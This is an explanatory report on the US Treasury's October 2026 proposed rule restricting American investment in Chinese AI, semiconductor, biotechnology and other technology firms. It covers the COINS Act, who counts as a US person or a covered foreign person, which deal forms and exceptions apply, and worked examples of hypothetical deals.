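# The October 2026 US Proposal to Restrict Investment in Chinese AI and Chip Companies

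## What the October 2026 proposal is and how it came about

On 22 October 2026 the US Department of the Treasury proposed a rule that would ban Americans from making many kinds of investment in Chinese companies working on artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, biotechnology and several other technologies, and require them to report certain others to the government. The draft, US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is not yet binding. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and Congress has ordered Treasury to issue a final version by 13 March 2027. Until a final version takes effect, investors must follow the regulations in force since 2 January 2025 (the "current rule"), which are in Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The October draft (the "proposal") would replace them with a new Part 851.

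The proposed limits are not yet in force, though headlines could suggest otherwise. The title of Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026), for instance, puts the change in the present tense. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told the Associated Press that the proposal is "just the first step in a fairly long process" (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). The current rule already bans some deals, so Americans cannot invest freely even before March.

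The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the proposal is not retroactive. Treasury also plans to add dates to Part 850, the current rule, so that it continues to apply to what investors did while it was in force. A fund that broke the current rule in 2026 would therefore still be liable after the replacement took effect.

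### Rules on money leaving the country

An outbound investment rule bans a country's investors from making certain deals abroad or requires them to report those deals. Governments more often screen incoming investment. The United States does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses and property for security risks. Lawyers have therefore nicknamed the outbound programme "reverse CFIUS", which the law firm Skadden used in the title of *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

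The nickname describes the direction of the money correctly but is misleading about the procedure. CFIUS reviews individual deals and can clear them, whereas Treasury does not approve deals one by one under the current outbound rule. The investor has to determine whether a deal is forbidden, reportable or allowed without a report, and can be penalized for getting it wrong. The proposal would let investors ask Treasury for a non-binding opinion, according to the department's press release, which a news site reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

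Export controls are a separate body of law. They are Commerce Department rules on selling or sharing goods, software and technology, and they can stop an American company from shipping an advanced chip to Shenzhen, but not from sending money there. A venture fund that only wires $5 million to a chip designer in Shanghai has exported no controlled item. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended outbound screening to Wiseman and Tang by arguing that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can.

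The rule directly binds "US persons", such as US citizens, residents and companies. It restricts their dealings with a "covered foreign person", which is a company or individual that has the required tie to a "country of concern" (above all China) and works on a listed technology. A deal between the two may be prohibited, which means the US person may not make the investment, or notifiable, which means the deal may go ahead but the US person must report it to Treasury. Reporting involves legal fees and some loss of privacy. In the current rule, Treasury requires reports for activities that may contribute to a threat to national security and bans deals involving activities that pose a "particularly acute" threat.

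### Why Treasury wants to restrict investment

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal was meant to prevent adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" that threaten national security. In the law behind the proposal, Congress was more specifically concerned about American money flowing into "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, when this benefits a rival's armed forces, its surveillance of its own population or its human rights abuses.

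In the executive order of August 2023 that began the programme, President Joe Biden cited the "intangible benefits" of American investment. He listed standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. These benefits are the basis of the official reply to an obvious objection, that China has plenty of its own money and a Chinese company turned away by a Californian fund can raise the same sum in Shanghai.

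In theory, when a well-known American fund buys a stake in a young company, other investors take the purchase as a sign of quality and offer money on better terms. A partner of the fund would also join the board, pass on what worked at other start-ups, and introduce engineers and customers. A Chinese state fund could provide the same money, but it would have more trouble providing the partner's advice and introductions.

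This reasoning explains why the proposal would leave out many purely financial investments, including purchases of stock, even though a large shareholder can put far more money into a company than a venture fund does. Somebody who buys listed shares through a broker brings no contacts or advice. But the reasoning weakens Treasury's case, because it implies that banning a passive investor who offers only money achieves little. The order also lists the benefits without quantifying them.

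### From the 2023 order to the 2026 proposal

Some members of Congress have wanted limits of this kind since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. President Biden acted first, issuing Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and identified three fields: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. Treasury published the first full draft of the current rule on 5 July 2024 and the final text on 15 November 2024. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

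Donald Trump returned to the presidency eighteen days later and left the rule in force. In February 2025 his administration issued the America First Investment Policy, which set out its approach to inbound and outbound investment and directed Treasury to consider extending the outbound restrictions to biotechnology. The policy changed no regulation by itself, but one of the largest additions in the 2026 proposal came from it.

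The programme still depended on a national emergency that Biden had declared. Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as Biden did on 6 August 2024, and a later president can end it. Congress provided a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), a note by the research firm's China analysts Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, credits the House Select Committee on China with driving the law.

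The Act writes the programme into the Defense Production Act of 1950. It names five sectors:

- semiconductors and microelectronics
- AI systems
- quantum information technologies
- supercomputing and other high-performance computing
- hypersonic systems, which can travel at five times the speed of sound

Treasury decides which technologies in these sectors are subject to an investment ban and which to a reporting requirement, and it sets the technical limits. It may also add sectors after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. It gave Treasury 450 days to write the regulations, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. The Act lasts seven years.

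The new countries may matter less than they appear to. Critics cited in Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026) pointed out that existing US sanctions already restrict business with them. That argument depends on the sanctions staying in force, and Wiseman and Tang noted that the proposal, which lists Russia, came days after Trump waived sanctions on Russia following a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin. Either way, most American technology investors are concerned mainly with China.

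The law firm Orrick wrote in *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) that the Act had no immediate effect when Trump signed it, and that the current rule would stay in force until new regulations replaced it. So if Treasury misses its deadline, investors will still be subject to the current rule.

The 450-day deadline for issuing the final rule is 13 March 2027. In 2024 Treasury took nineteen weeks to get from a published draft to a published final rule, and this time it has about twenty, so the deadline looks tight but feasible. The final text will specify when the rule takes effect. Treasury began enforcing the 2024 rule nearly seven weeks after publishing it. If it leaves a similar interval this time, a deal that closes in late March 2027 could still fall under the current rule.

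Lawyers and analysts describe the size of the change differently. Wiley writes that the proposal keeps the general framework and makes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries it covers, the most significant of which concern AI and biotechnology. Rhodium Group sees "uncharacteristically broad prohibitions" and says the two biggest expansions are the flat ban on investing in AI developers and the restrictions on biotechnology. Both descriptions fit the text. The proposal keeps the existing system of US persons, covered foreign persons, bans and reports almost unchanged. But Rhodium's description is more useful to investors in Chinese AI, because deals that now require only a report would become illegal.

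### What investors have reported so far

Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the current rule, or about five a month. They concerned chip and AI companies and came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs.

That number is hard to interpret because it counts only notifiable deals that were reported. It omits prohibited deals that funds dropped on legal advice and deals that investors should have reported but did not. Treasury writes that it has been "closely monitoring" such unreported deals, as well as some investments that the current rule may have banned, but it does not give a count of either. A hundred filings could therefore mean that few Americans still make such investments, that the rule has deterred many others, or that some investors are not complying.

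The proposal would also change what future counts of filings measure. Once a ban replaces the duty to report investments in Chinese AI developers, lawful filings about them should largely disappear. Those filings are one of Treasury's sources of information about where American money in the field is going.

### Why the proposal calls AI "super intelligence"

The proposal uses the term "super intelligence systems", or SI systems, where the current rule uses "AI systems". The new term does not mean AI beyond human ability. It comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, a little over three weeks before Treasury released the draft. Trump had argued at the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports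 in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. "Super intelligence" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

The order directs federal agencies to use the new name in their documents and gives it the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which includes a program that recommends films. Superintelligence usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An investor who read the proposal with that meaning in mind would think a very broad ban was very narrow. Treasury's draft defines an SI system separately, and Rhodium Group interprets that definition as covering anything that runs on a model, from agent software to drones.

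The order does not rewrite older laws and regulations, as Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so the COINS Act and the current rule still say "artificial intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will not adopt the new name for AI in general.

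### The current rule and the proposal compared

The treatment of AI in this table follows WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2 January 2025 | Open for comment until 7 December 2026 |
| Countries of concern | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | The same, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
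| Sectors | Semiconductors and microelectronics; quantum information technologies; AI | The same, plus high-performance computing and supercomputing; hypersonic systems; biotechnology |
| Investment in AI developers | Banned for certain end uses or above certain levels of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model); reportable in certain other cases | Banned if the company develops any SI system |

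### An example deal

A hypothetical deal illustrates how the rule works. A California venture fund is considering paying $5 million for 8% of a young company, valuing the company at $62.5 million. The company is incorporated in Singapore, but most of its staff work in Shenzhen, China. It builds AI agent software, meaning programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

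Rhodium Group thinks the part of the proposal dealing with Singapore addresses is meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus AI case. Manus is a Chinese start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The American venture firm Benchmark Capital invested in it, and according to Rhodium, Treasury struggled to justify its review of that investment.

Before it signs, the fund has to answer these questions, in this order:

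1. Which rule will be in force when the deal closes? In December 2026 it is the current rule. For a closing in the spring of 2027 or later, the answer depends on the starting date in the final text.
2. Is the fund a US person, and do its partners have duties of their own?
3. Does a company with Singaporean papers and a mostly Shenzhen workforce have the required tie to China?
4. Does the rule cover the purchase of an 8% stake for $5 million, or is this an excepted deal, which escapes because of its form or size?
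5. Is AI agent software a listed technology, and if so, is the deal prohibited or notifiable?
6. Is the company, or an affiliate, on a government list that makes matters worse? Under the proposal an otherwise notifiable deal would become a prohibited one if the company appeared on the 1260H List, the Pentagon's list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies.
7. How thoroughly must the fund investigate all this, and what must it send to Treasury?

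If the answer to the third question is no, or an exception applies at the fourth, the fund can usually go ahead without asking the rest. If it reaches the fifth, the result depends on which rule applies. The current rule would require the fund to find out what the software is for and how much computing went into training it, while the proposal would only require it to ask whether the company develops an SI system.

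## Who must obey the rule and which companies count as Chinese

It is often not obvious whether an investor is a US person or whether a company has the required tie to a country of concern. For example, a French engineer working in San Francisco is a US person for these purposes, and a company incorporated in Singapore can count as Chinese.

### US persons and the foreign companies they control

The COINS Act defines a US person in a passage that appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, a legal database's copy of the statute. The term covers:

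- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder)
- a company, fund or other organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches
- any person in the United States

The current rule uses the same definition. Under this definition, an American who has lived in Shanghai for twenty years is a US person, and a Chinese citizen is also a US person during a business trip to Los Angeles.

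A foreign branch is legally part of the company that opened it, so the Hong Kong branch of a New York bank is also a US person. A subsidiary is a separate company, so one that the bank registered in Hong Kong would be foreign, and an investor could escape the rule by setting up such a subsidiary.

To prevent this, the current rule has a category called the "controlled foreign entity". Under the US Treasury's final text of 2024, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, a US person controls a foreign entity if it holds more than half of the votes in the entity or on its board, and controls a foreign fund if it is the fund's general partner (the party that runs it) or investment adviser. The source of the money makes no difference, so a Cayman Islands fund with 95% of its money from the Gulf is a controlled foreign entity if a Californian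 firm runs it. An American company with 40% of the votes in a Korean joint venture usually does not control it.

The American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign entity from making a prohibited deal, and it must report the entity's notifiable deals to Treasury. In October 2026, Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme. It fined Amidi, LLC $200,000 for failing to report that a foreign entity Amidi controlled had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Chinese AI firm.

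The COINS Act covers subsidiaries more directly. Treasury may ban prohibited deals by a US person "including its controlled foreign entities", according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4581*. That wording could support a stricter rule, under which a parent would be liable if its subsidiary knowingly made a banned investment, even if the parent had taken reasonable precautions.

### Americans who work for foreign firms

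A London fund with no American owner or manager is neither a US person nor a controlled foreign entity, so it can buy a stake in a Chinese chip company without consulting Treasury. However, an American partner at the fund would still be a US person.

The current rule forbids such people to "knowingly direct" a foreign firm's deal that would be prohibited for an American, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains. A person directs a deal if they have the authority to make the firm's decisions, or to take a substantial part in them, and use it to order or approve the investment. Officers, directors and other executives have that authority, but a junior analyst who builds the financial model normally does not.

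An American executive can avoid a violation by recusal, which means staying out of the deal. Suppose the London fund has an investment committee of seven, one of them American, and is considering a Chinese chip designer that Americans may not invest in. The American member must not:

- vote on the deal, take part in the formal decision in any other way, or make a recommendation
- review, edit, comment on, approve or sign the deal documents
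- negotiate with the chip designer

The other six can then lawfully approve the investment. The Chinese company still gets the fund's money, and the rule only removes the American's judgement and contacts from the transaction. This makes some sense if US officials are most worried about the contacts, but it would be a strange design for a rule meant to deny Chinese companies capital.

Americans who direct a foreign company's deal currently have no duty to report it if it is notifiable rather than prohibited. Rhodium Group reports that, under the proposal, American executives at foreign companies would have to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly directed. The idea came from Congress, which included directing notifiable deals, as well as prohibited ones, in the Act's list of covered transactions. Treasury could probably soften the reporting duty in response to comments,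 but it would have more trouble dropping it.

By filing a personal report, the American executive in London would be giving the US government information that a non-US employer may regard as confidential. To avoid this, the executive could recuse from notifiable deals too, or the fund could keep Americans off any committee that handles China. Rhodium Group expects the new duty to complicate recusal, and it describes a concern that the rules make US persons look like liabilities to their employers.

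The proposal would ban investments in Chinese AI developers outright, so an American executive would have to stay out of those deals. The personal report would matter mainly for technologies that remained notifiable, such as ordinary chips.

Rhodium Group writes that Treasury worries American drug companies will lose access to Chinese research while European competitors keep theirs. The "knowingly directing" provision reduces that disadvantage only slightly. A Swiss drug company could not have its American finance chief approve a banned purchase in Shanghai, but it could still make the purchase.

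### The countries on the list

The current rule covers only China, with Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan, and the proposal adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The Act also named Venezuela, but only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". Shalal (2026), in *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*, reports that Treasury left it out of the proposal because US forces captured Maduro in January and the regime "no longer exists". Maduro's former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, now leads the government, and Treasury decided that her government does not meet Congress's definition. No other country on the list has a condition like this, so a change of leader in Cuba or Iran would not have the same effect.

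Treasury added that the rule could still apply to certain investments in Venezuelan entities, but did not say which. One possibility is a company in Caracas that a Chinese or Russian firm owns or controls. Such a company could have the required tie through its owner even though Venezuela is not a country of concern.

The longer list could also affect companies in countries that are not on it. The Act adds together the stakes of owners from countries of concern and does not appear to require that the owners all come from the same country. If a Chinese company held 30% of a Dubai start-up and a Russian company held 25%, their combined 55% would exceed the Act's 50% threshold. Such cases are presumably rare.

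### Where a company is registered and where it works

A company has the tie required of a covered foreign person if it meets any one of several tests.

The simplest tests concern location. Under the current rule, a company has the required tie if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. Incorporation is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of where a company works, because founders can register a company almost anywhere. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, a structure familiar to foreign investors.

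The other location tests apply regardless of where a company is registered. Under the current rule, a company's principal place of business is where its managers direct and coordinate its activities. If ten managers in Singapore run a company with ninety engineers in Shenzhen, its principal place of business is Singapore.

The proposal would change that answer. According to Rhodium Group, it would expand the definition to include the place where a company does its main business, even if its formal headquarters is elsewhere. Shenzhen would then probably count as a principal place of business because the ninety engineers work there. A company with its engineers in Shenzhen, its managers in Singapore and nearly all of its sales in the United States would be a harder case, since lawyers could argue about which activity was the main one.

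Rhodium Group also says that the new tests would bring in many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands. That seems partly right, but a Cayman company managed from Shanghai already meets the current test for principal place of business. Investors can buy into it freely today mainly because the current rule does not cover biotechnology.

### Counting Chinese owners

A company with no office in China can still count as Chinese because of its owners. Under the current rule, it does if Chinese citizens, companies and public bodies together hold at least 50% of its equity, its votes or the voting power of its board. Clifford Chance (2025) compares this test with the one in the COINS Act, which differs on whose shares count.

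Take the Singapore company in the running example, and suppose that after the deal it would have these owners:

| Owner | Stake |
|---|---|
| A venture fund based in Shenzhen | 30% |
| The founder, a Chinese citizen | 25% |
| The Californian fund | 8% |
| Investors from other countries | 37% |

The current rule adds the two Chinese owners' stakes together. Their 30% and 25% total 55%, so the company has the required tie even though neither owner has a majority.

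The Act also adds stakes together and uses a 50% threshold. It counts stakes held by governments, companies that meet a location test, and individuals who belong to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party or to the political leadership of a country of concern. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out that this narrows the test by leaving out ordinary citizens. Under the Act's wording, the founder's 25% therefore doesn't count, and the total is 30%, below the threshold. If a Beijing company held the 25% instead, the total would be 55% under both versions.

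The current rule has another 50% test, based on a company's finances. A company is itself a covered foreign person if it has a stake, a board seat or contractual power in Chinese firms working on listed technologies, and those firms account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. For example, if a German robot maker gets 60% of its revenue from a Shenzhen subsidiary that does work the rule covers, an American who wants to buy a stake in the German parent has to follow the rule.

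The Act eliminates this test, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes. The German company itself might then fall outside the definition. But the Act covers both direct and indirect purchases of stakes in covered foreign persons, so Treasury could argue that an American investor who bought part of the parent had indirectly bought part of the Shenzhen subsidiary.

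### Control without ownership

Ownership percentages are easy to change. If Chinese investors held 54% of a company and it issued new shares to outsiders equal to 8% of the enlarged total, the Chinese stake would fall to 49.7%, though the same people could still be running the company.

The proposal uses a test of "control or direction". According to Rhodium Group, a company meets the test if a Chinese public body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management, "whether through the ownership of voting ...". For example, a founder who is a Chinese citizen might own 10% of the shares but have an agreement with the other shareholders to choose the chief executive and most of the board. The company would then meet the control test, but not a test based on ownership alone.

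The current rule already uses similar language for companies that the Chinese government controls. The proposal would extend that language to private Chinese companies and individuals. This is a large expansion, because far more businesses have a Chinese founder than are controlled by the Chinese state.

This is also broader than the definition Congress wrote. The Act's definition covers companies with a location tie and companies under the direction or control of a country of concern, its government or its political leaders. It does not mention ordinary citizens. Treasury can reply that Congress made the whole definition "subject to regulations" and left Treasury to define "direction or control of a country of concern". It seems fair for commenters to question whether this is enough to cover a private citizen with no connection to the state.

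### The Manus case

Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore, shows why Treasury wants these changes. In spring 2025, a few months after the current rule took effect, it emerged that Treasury was looking into Benchmark's investment in the company. Proskauer's *Treasury's Latest Moves* told investors about the inquiry.

The current tests help explain why Treasury had trouble justifying its review. If a company is registered and headquartered in Singapore, Treasury loses the two simplest grounds for calling it Chinese. Treasury must then rely on where the company's managers run it from and how much of it Chinese people own. The company can change both by moving its senior managers abroad and raising money from foreign investors, which reduces the founders' percentage.

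Two of the proposed changes address this. If most of a company's work stayed in China, the wider definition of principal place of business would cover it despite its Singapore headquarters. If the work left China too, the control test could still apply if a Chinese citizen still directed the company's management. Rhodium Group also reads the proposal's definition of an SI system as including agent software, which Manus makes. Under that reading, a company like Manus could not argue that its product falls outside the rule.

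A company could still leave the rule's scope by moving its main activities out of China and handing control to people who are neither Chinese citizens nor permanent residents of China. It might then no longer be Chinese in any sense that matters to American security. The Chinese government may object to such a move, as it is adding restrictions on what can leave the country.

### Are the wider tests worth their cost?

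The case for them follows from the official reason for the programme. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told Shalal that the concern was "about the network, the supply chain" that come with an investment, as well as the money. Engineers in Shenzhen could benefit from that network even if their company were incorporated in Singapore. If incorporating there were enough to avoid the rule, it would mostly burden companies without good legal advice.

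The Act's separate clause against evasion is not an adequate substitute. Start-ups have ordinary reasons to move abroad, such as finding foreign customers. And if a company does not meet the definition of a covered foreign person, it is hard to say what prohibition the investor has evaded.

The wider tests would make investors examine many companies with only slight Chinese links. Treasury said it had drawn the current programme's scope narrowly "to avoid unintended impacts" on the wider economy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Control by contract is harder to check than ownership, because a list of shareholders does not show who can appoint the chief executive. Investors would have to read side agreements and decide what "direct its management" means in each case. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the new rule would require "more substantial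 compliance programs".

The number of reports Treasury receives will not measure the work of checking who controls a company, because a fund that spends three weeks establishing that a Korean start-up has no Chinese controller has nothing to report.

The control test could also cover companies that do no business in China. For example, an AI company in Toronto might have no staff, customers or investors in China, but a founder who came from China as a student, still has a Chinese passport, and controls the board. As Rhodium Group describes the test, this company would have the required tie, and American funds could not invest in it. The current rule already covers some companies like this because it counts a Chinese citizen's shares, so a founder with 60% would take the company over the 50% line. The proposal would add companies whose founders have sold most of their shares but kept control.

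The rule probably wouldn't cover the same company if it were registered in Delaware, because the Act's definition applies only to a "foreign person". The rule might therefore encourage some founders to register in the United States. Others would stay where they are and take money from investors in Tokyo or Abu Dhabi. A Chinese founder would also have less reason to move a whole company to Singapore if it still couldn't raise American money there, and it is not obvious that the United States benefits if that company stays in Shenzhen.

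The wider definition of principal place of business is much easier to justify than the control test. It targets companies that have moved their legal registration out of China but kept their work there, and an investor can usually find out where a start-up's engineers work. The control test is better suited to a narrower group, such as companies whose controller lives in China or acts for the Chinese state. Applying it to every Chinese citizen in the world would cover many people with no evident connection to the danger Treasury describes.

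### The example deal under both rules

The Californian fund is a US person because it was formed under US law. Its partners are US persons too, including any foreign citizens who work in the California office. The fund would not avoid the rule by investing the $5 million through a Cayman vehicle run by its managers, because that vehicle would be a controlled foreign entity.

A partner who joined the Singapore company's board would have a continuing duty, because the company is foreign and a director has authority over its decisions. If the company later wanted to buy a Chinese chip designer that Americans may not invest in, the partner would have to stay out of the decision. Under the proposal, the partner would also have to report any notifiable purchase he or she helped approve.

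Suppose the company's senior managers work in Singapore, most of its staff are in Shenzhen, and its owners are those listed earlier. The tests would give the results below, based on the Act's wording for ownership and Rhodium Group's account of the proposal for principal place of business and control.

| Test | Current rule | COINS Act and proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore: not met | Singapore: not met |
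| Principal place of business | Managers run the company from Singapore: not met | Main activities probably in Shenzhen: met |
| 50% ownership | 30% + 25% = 55%: met | Only the Shenzhen fund's 30% counts: not met |
| Control | Applies only to control by the Chinese government: not met | Met if the founder or the Shenzhen fund can direct the management |

The company has the required tie under both rules, though for different reasons, so the fund has to go on to the next question in either case. But if the founder sold 10 percentage points to a Korean investor before the deal, the Chinese stakes would total 45%. The current rule would no longer treat the company as Chinese, and the fund could invest without telling Treasury. The sale would make no difference under the proposal, because the engineers would still be in Shenzhen.

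## Which kinds of deal are covered and which are exempt

Whether the rule covers an American investment in a Chinese chip company depends on the form of the deal. A Boston fund that buys new shares directly from a Shanghai chip designer has made a covered investment, but a Boston retiree who buys the same company's shares through a broker after it lists on a stock exchange usually has not.

### The forms of investment the rule covers

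The current rule lists the covered deals, and Congress wrote a similar list into the COINS Act. The Act uses the term "covered national security transactions" instead of "covered transactions", but the law firm Covington (2025) considers the definitions essentially identical. The conditions below come from the US Treasury's 2024 text, and the examples are invented.

| Form of deal | When the rule covers it | Example |
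|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | The company is a covered foreign person, however small the stake | A Boston fund buys 3% of a Shanghai chip designer |
| Convertible interests | The investor can get shares later | A Seattle investor pays a Beijing start-up $500,000 for a note that turns into shares at its next funding round |
| Loans with ownership or control rights | The lender gets a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or something similar | A New York lender provides $10 million to a Shenzhen chip maker and receives a board seat |
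| Joint ventures | The partner is from a country of concern and the venture will work on a listed technology | An American electronics company and a Shanghai partner set up a company in Malaysia to design chips |
| New facilities or operations | The project creates a covered foreign person or moves an existing Chinese company into a listed technology | A Texas company leases a building in Suzhou and opens a chip design subsidiary there |
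| Stakes in foreign funds | The investor knows the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the listed sectors, and the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it | An Ohio pension fund puts money into a Cayman Islands venture fund that buys into Chinese chip companies |

Start-ups often raise their first money through convertible interests, because nobody knows yet what the company is worth. The investor pays now and gets shares later, at a price that depends on a future funding round. The current rule covers both the purchase of the interest and its conversion into shares. A US investor therefore has to check a Chinese start-up again before converting, since the company may have moved into a listed technology in the meantime.

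The rule does not cover ordinary loans. If the New York lender charged 8% interest and had no say in the business, it could lend the $10 million without telling Treasury. If the contract also gave it 5% of the chip maker's profits, the rule would cover the loan, because the lender would then benefit from the company's success as an owner would.

The provision on new facilities bars an American company from building a Chinese chip business that it would not be allowed to buy. The provision on joint ventures applies wherever the venture is located, so the Malaysian address does not exempt the venture in the example.

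Ordinary trade is not covered. An American company can buy components from a Chinese supplier, sell it software or license its patents without making a covered investment, though export controls may restrict what it sells. A licence to sell a Chinese company's drug is not by itself a covered investment either.

### What the exceptions have in common

Most of the exceptions are for investors who provide money and little else. Skadden says the COINS Act largely keeps the current exceptions. US Treasury says its proposal uses concepts from the current rule where the Act allows, so the conditions described here will probably remain, though the final text could change the details.

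An investor loses the exception for listed securities, registered funds, passive fund stakes or derivatives if the deal gives it rights in the Chinese company beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". Those protections include a right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones, or a veto over selling the whole business, but not a right to appoint a director. A fund that bought 2% of a listed Chinese chip company and negotiated a board seat could therefore not use the exception.

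### The exceptions one by one

Americans may buy publicly traded securities, whether they trade on an exchange in any country or "over the counter" (through dealers). The buyer of a few hundred shares normally has no contact with the company, and the money usually goes to another shareholder rather than to the company.

*Index and mutual funds.* Americans may buy shares in funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including index funds and exchange-traded funds. Without this exception, a saver with an emerging-markets fund would have to investigate every Chinese company in it. The exception does not cover the fund's own purchases. A mutual fund formed in the United States is a US person, so it needs a separate exception to buy shares in a Chinese company, usually the one for listed securities.

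*Passive fund stakes.* A limited partner puts money into a fund but does not run it. The current rule exempts a limited partner who commits no more than $2 million to the fund, or who has a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its money for deals the rule would cover.

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. The current rule exempts derivatives that give no right to acquire shares or assets in the Chinese company, or any rights that go with shares. For example, if two banks bet on the share price of a Chinese chip maker, the company receives no money. An option to buy shares in an unlisted Chinese start-up does not qualify for this exemption, because the holder can become an owner.

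*Transactions within a corporate group.* An American parent can keep paying for its Chinese subsidiary's work if that work does not involve a listed technology, or if the subsidiary was already doing it before 2 January 2025. For example, a parent could send its Shanghai subsidiary $20 million to pay a chip design team that started in 2022. The exception would not cover a team that started in 2026. Treasury evidently did not want to force American companies to abandon existing operations immediately. For fields that the proposal adds, such as biotechnology, the protection for existing work will depend on the cut-off date in the final rule.

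An American who works for a Chinese AI company can accept shares or options as pay and exercise the options later. This is a sensible limit on an investment rule, but it fits awkwardly with the official concern about know-how, because an experienced American engineer may do far more for a start-up than a passive investor with $1 million.

*Full buyouts.* An American may buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Treasury has little reason to prevent such a deal, because it ends Chinese ownership of the technology.

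The current rule also has narrower exemptions for some payments that investors promised before it took effect, and for some shares that a bank receives when a borrower defaults on a loan from a group of banks. Congress added an exemption for authorized intelligence activities, the legal news site Mondaq reports.

### What Congress changed

The law firm Pillsbury separates the exceptions Congress carried over from those it added. The most important new exception for start-up investors covers "de minimis" deals, meaning deals too small to matter.

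| Exception | Current rule | COINS Act and proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Listed securities | Yes, without special rights | The Act keeps it, and the proposal would exclude stock purchases |
| Passive fund stakes | Up to $2 million, or with a contractual assurance | The Act keeps an exception for some stakes |
| Full buyouts | Yes | The Act keeps it |
| Small direct investments | No | The Act adds it, and the proposal would exempt investments of up to $50,000 |
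| Underwriting and other bank services | No general exception | The Act adds it |

Wiseman and Tang report that the rule would apply only to investments that "exceed $50,000", so an investment of exactly $50,000 would be exempt. They do not explain how an investor should add up several payments to the same company, or whether a small investor who takes a board seat would lose the exemption.

Those details could determine whether an investment is exempt. Suppose an investor puts $30,000 into a start-up in April and another $30,000 in September. Each payment is below the limit, but the total is not. Investors would be unwise to split a larger investment to stay below the limit, because the Act has a clause against evasion.

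### A $40,000 angel investment

An angel investor is an individual who puts personal money into very young companies. An American engineer who pays $40,000 for 1% of a Beijing start-up that develops AI models would be one example.

The current rule has no minimum size for a direct investment like this, so the engineer may have to report the purchase or, with some models, may be banned from making it. The proposal would exempt this purchase. But if the engineer paid $60,000 for 1.5%, the proposal would ban the purchase because the start-up develops an SI system. The proposal is stricter than the current rule on most AI deals but more lenient on the smallest ones.

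The proposed exemption for small investments would not have covered Amidi's $92,478 investment, which was small for venture capital but nearly twice the limit. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the company's fine to July 2026, three months before the proposal.

The threshold is harder to apply to convertible notes. If the engineer bought a $40,000 note and the start-up did well, the note might convert into shares worth $200,000. It would make sense to count the original $40,000, because the engineer would pay nothing more at conversion. Otherwise an investor could lawfully buy a note and later be unable to collect the shares.

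The exemption is reasonable in that reporting a $40,000 investment can cost a noticeable fraction of it in legal fees, and Treasury has little use for such reports. But it conflicts with the theory behind the programme. If American investors are dangerous mainly because of their advice and contacts, the size of an investment is a poor measure of the danger. A former executive of a leading AI company could invest $40,000, introduce the founders to a dozen engineers and help them hire, while a passive investor with $500,000 might do none of this.

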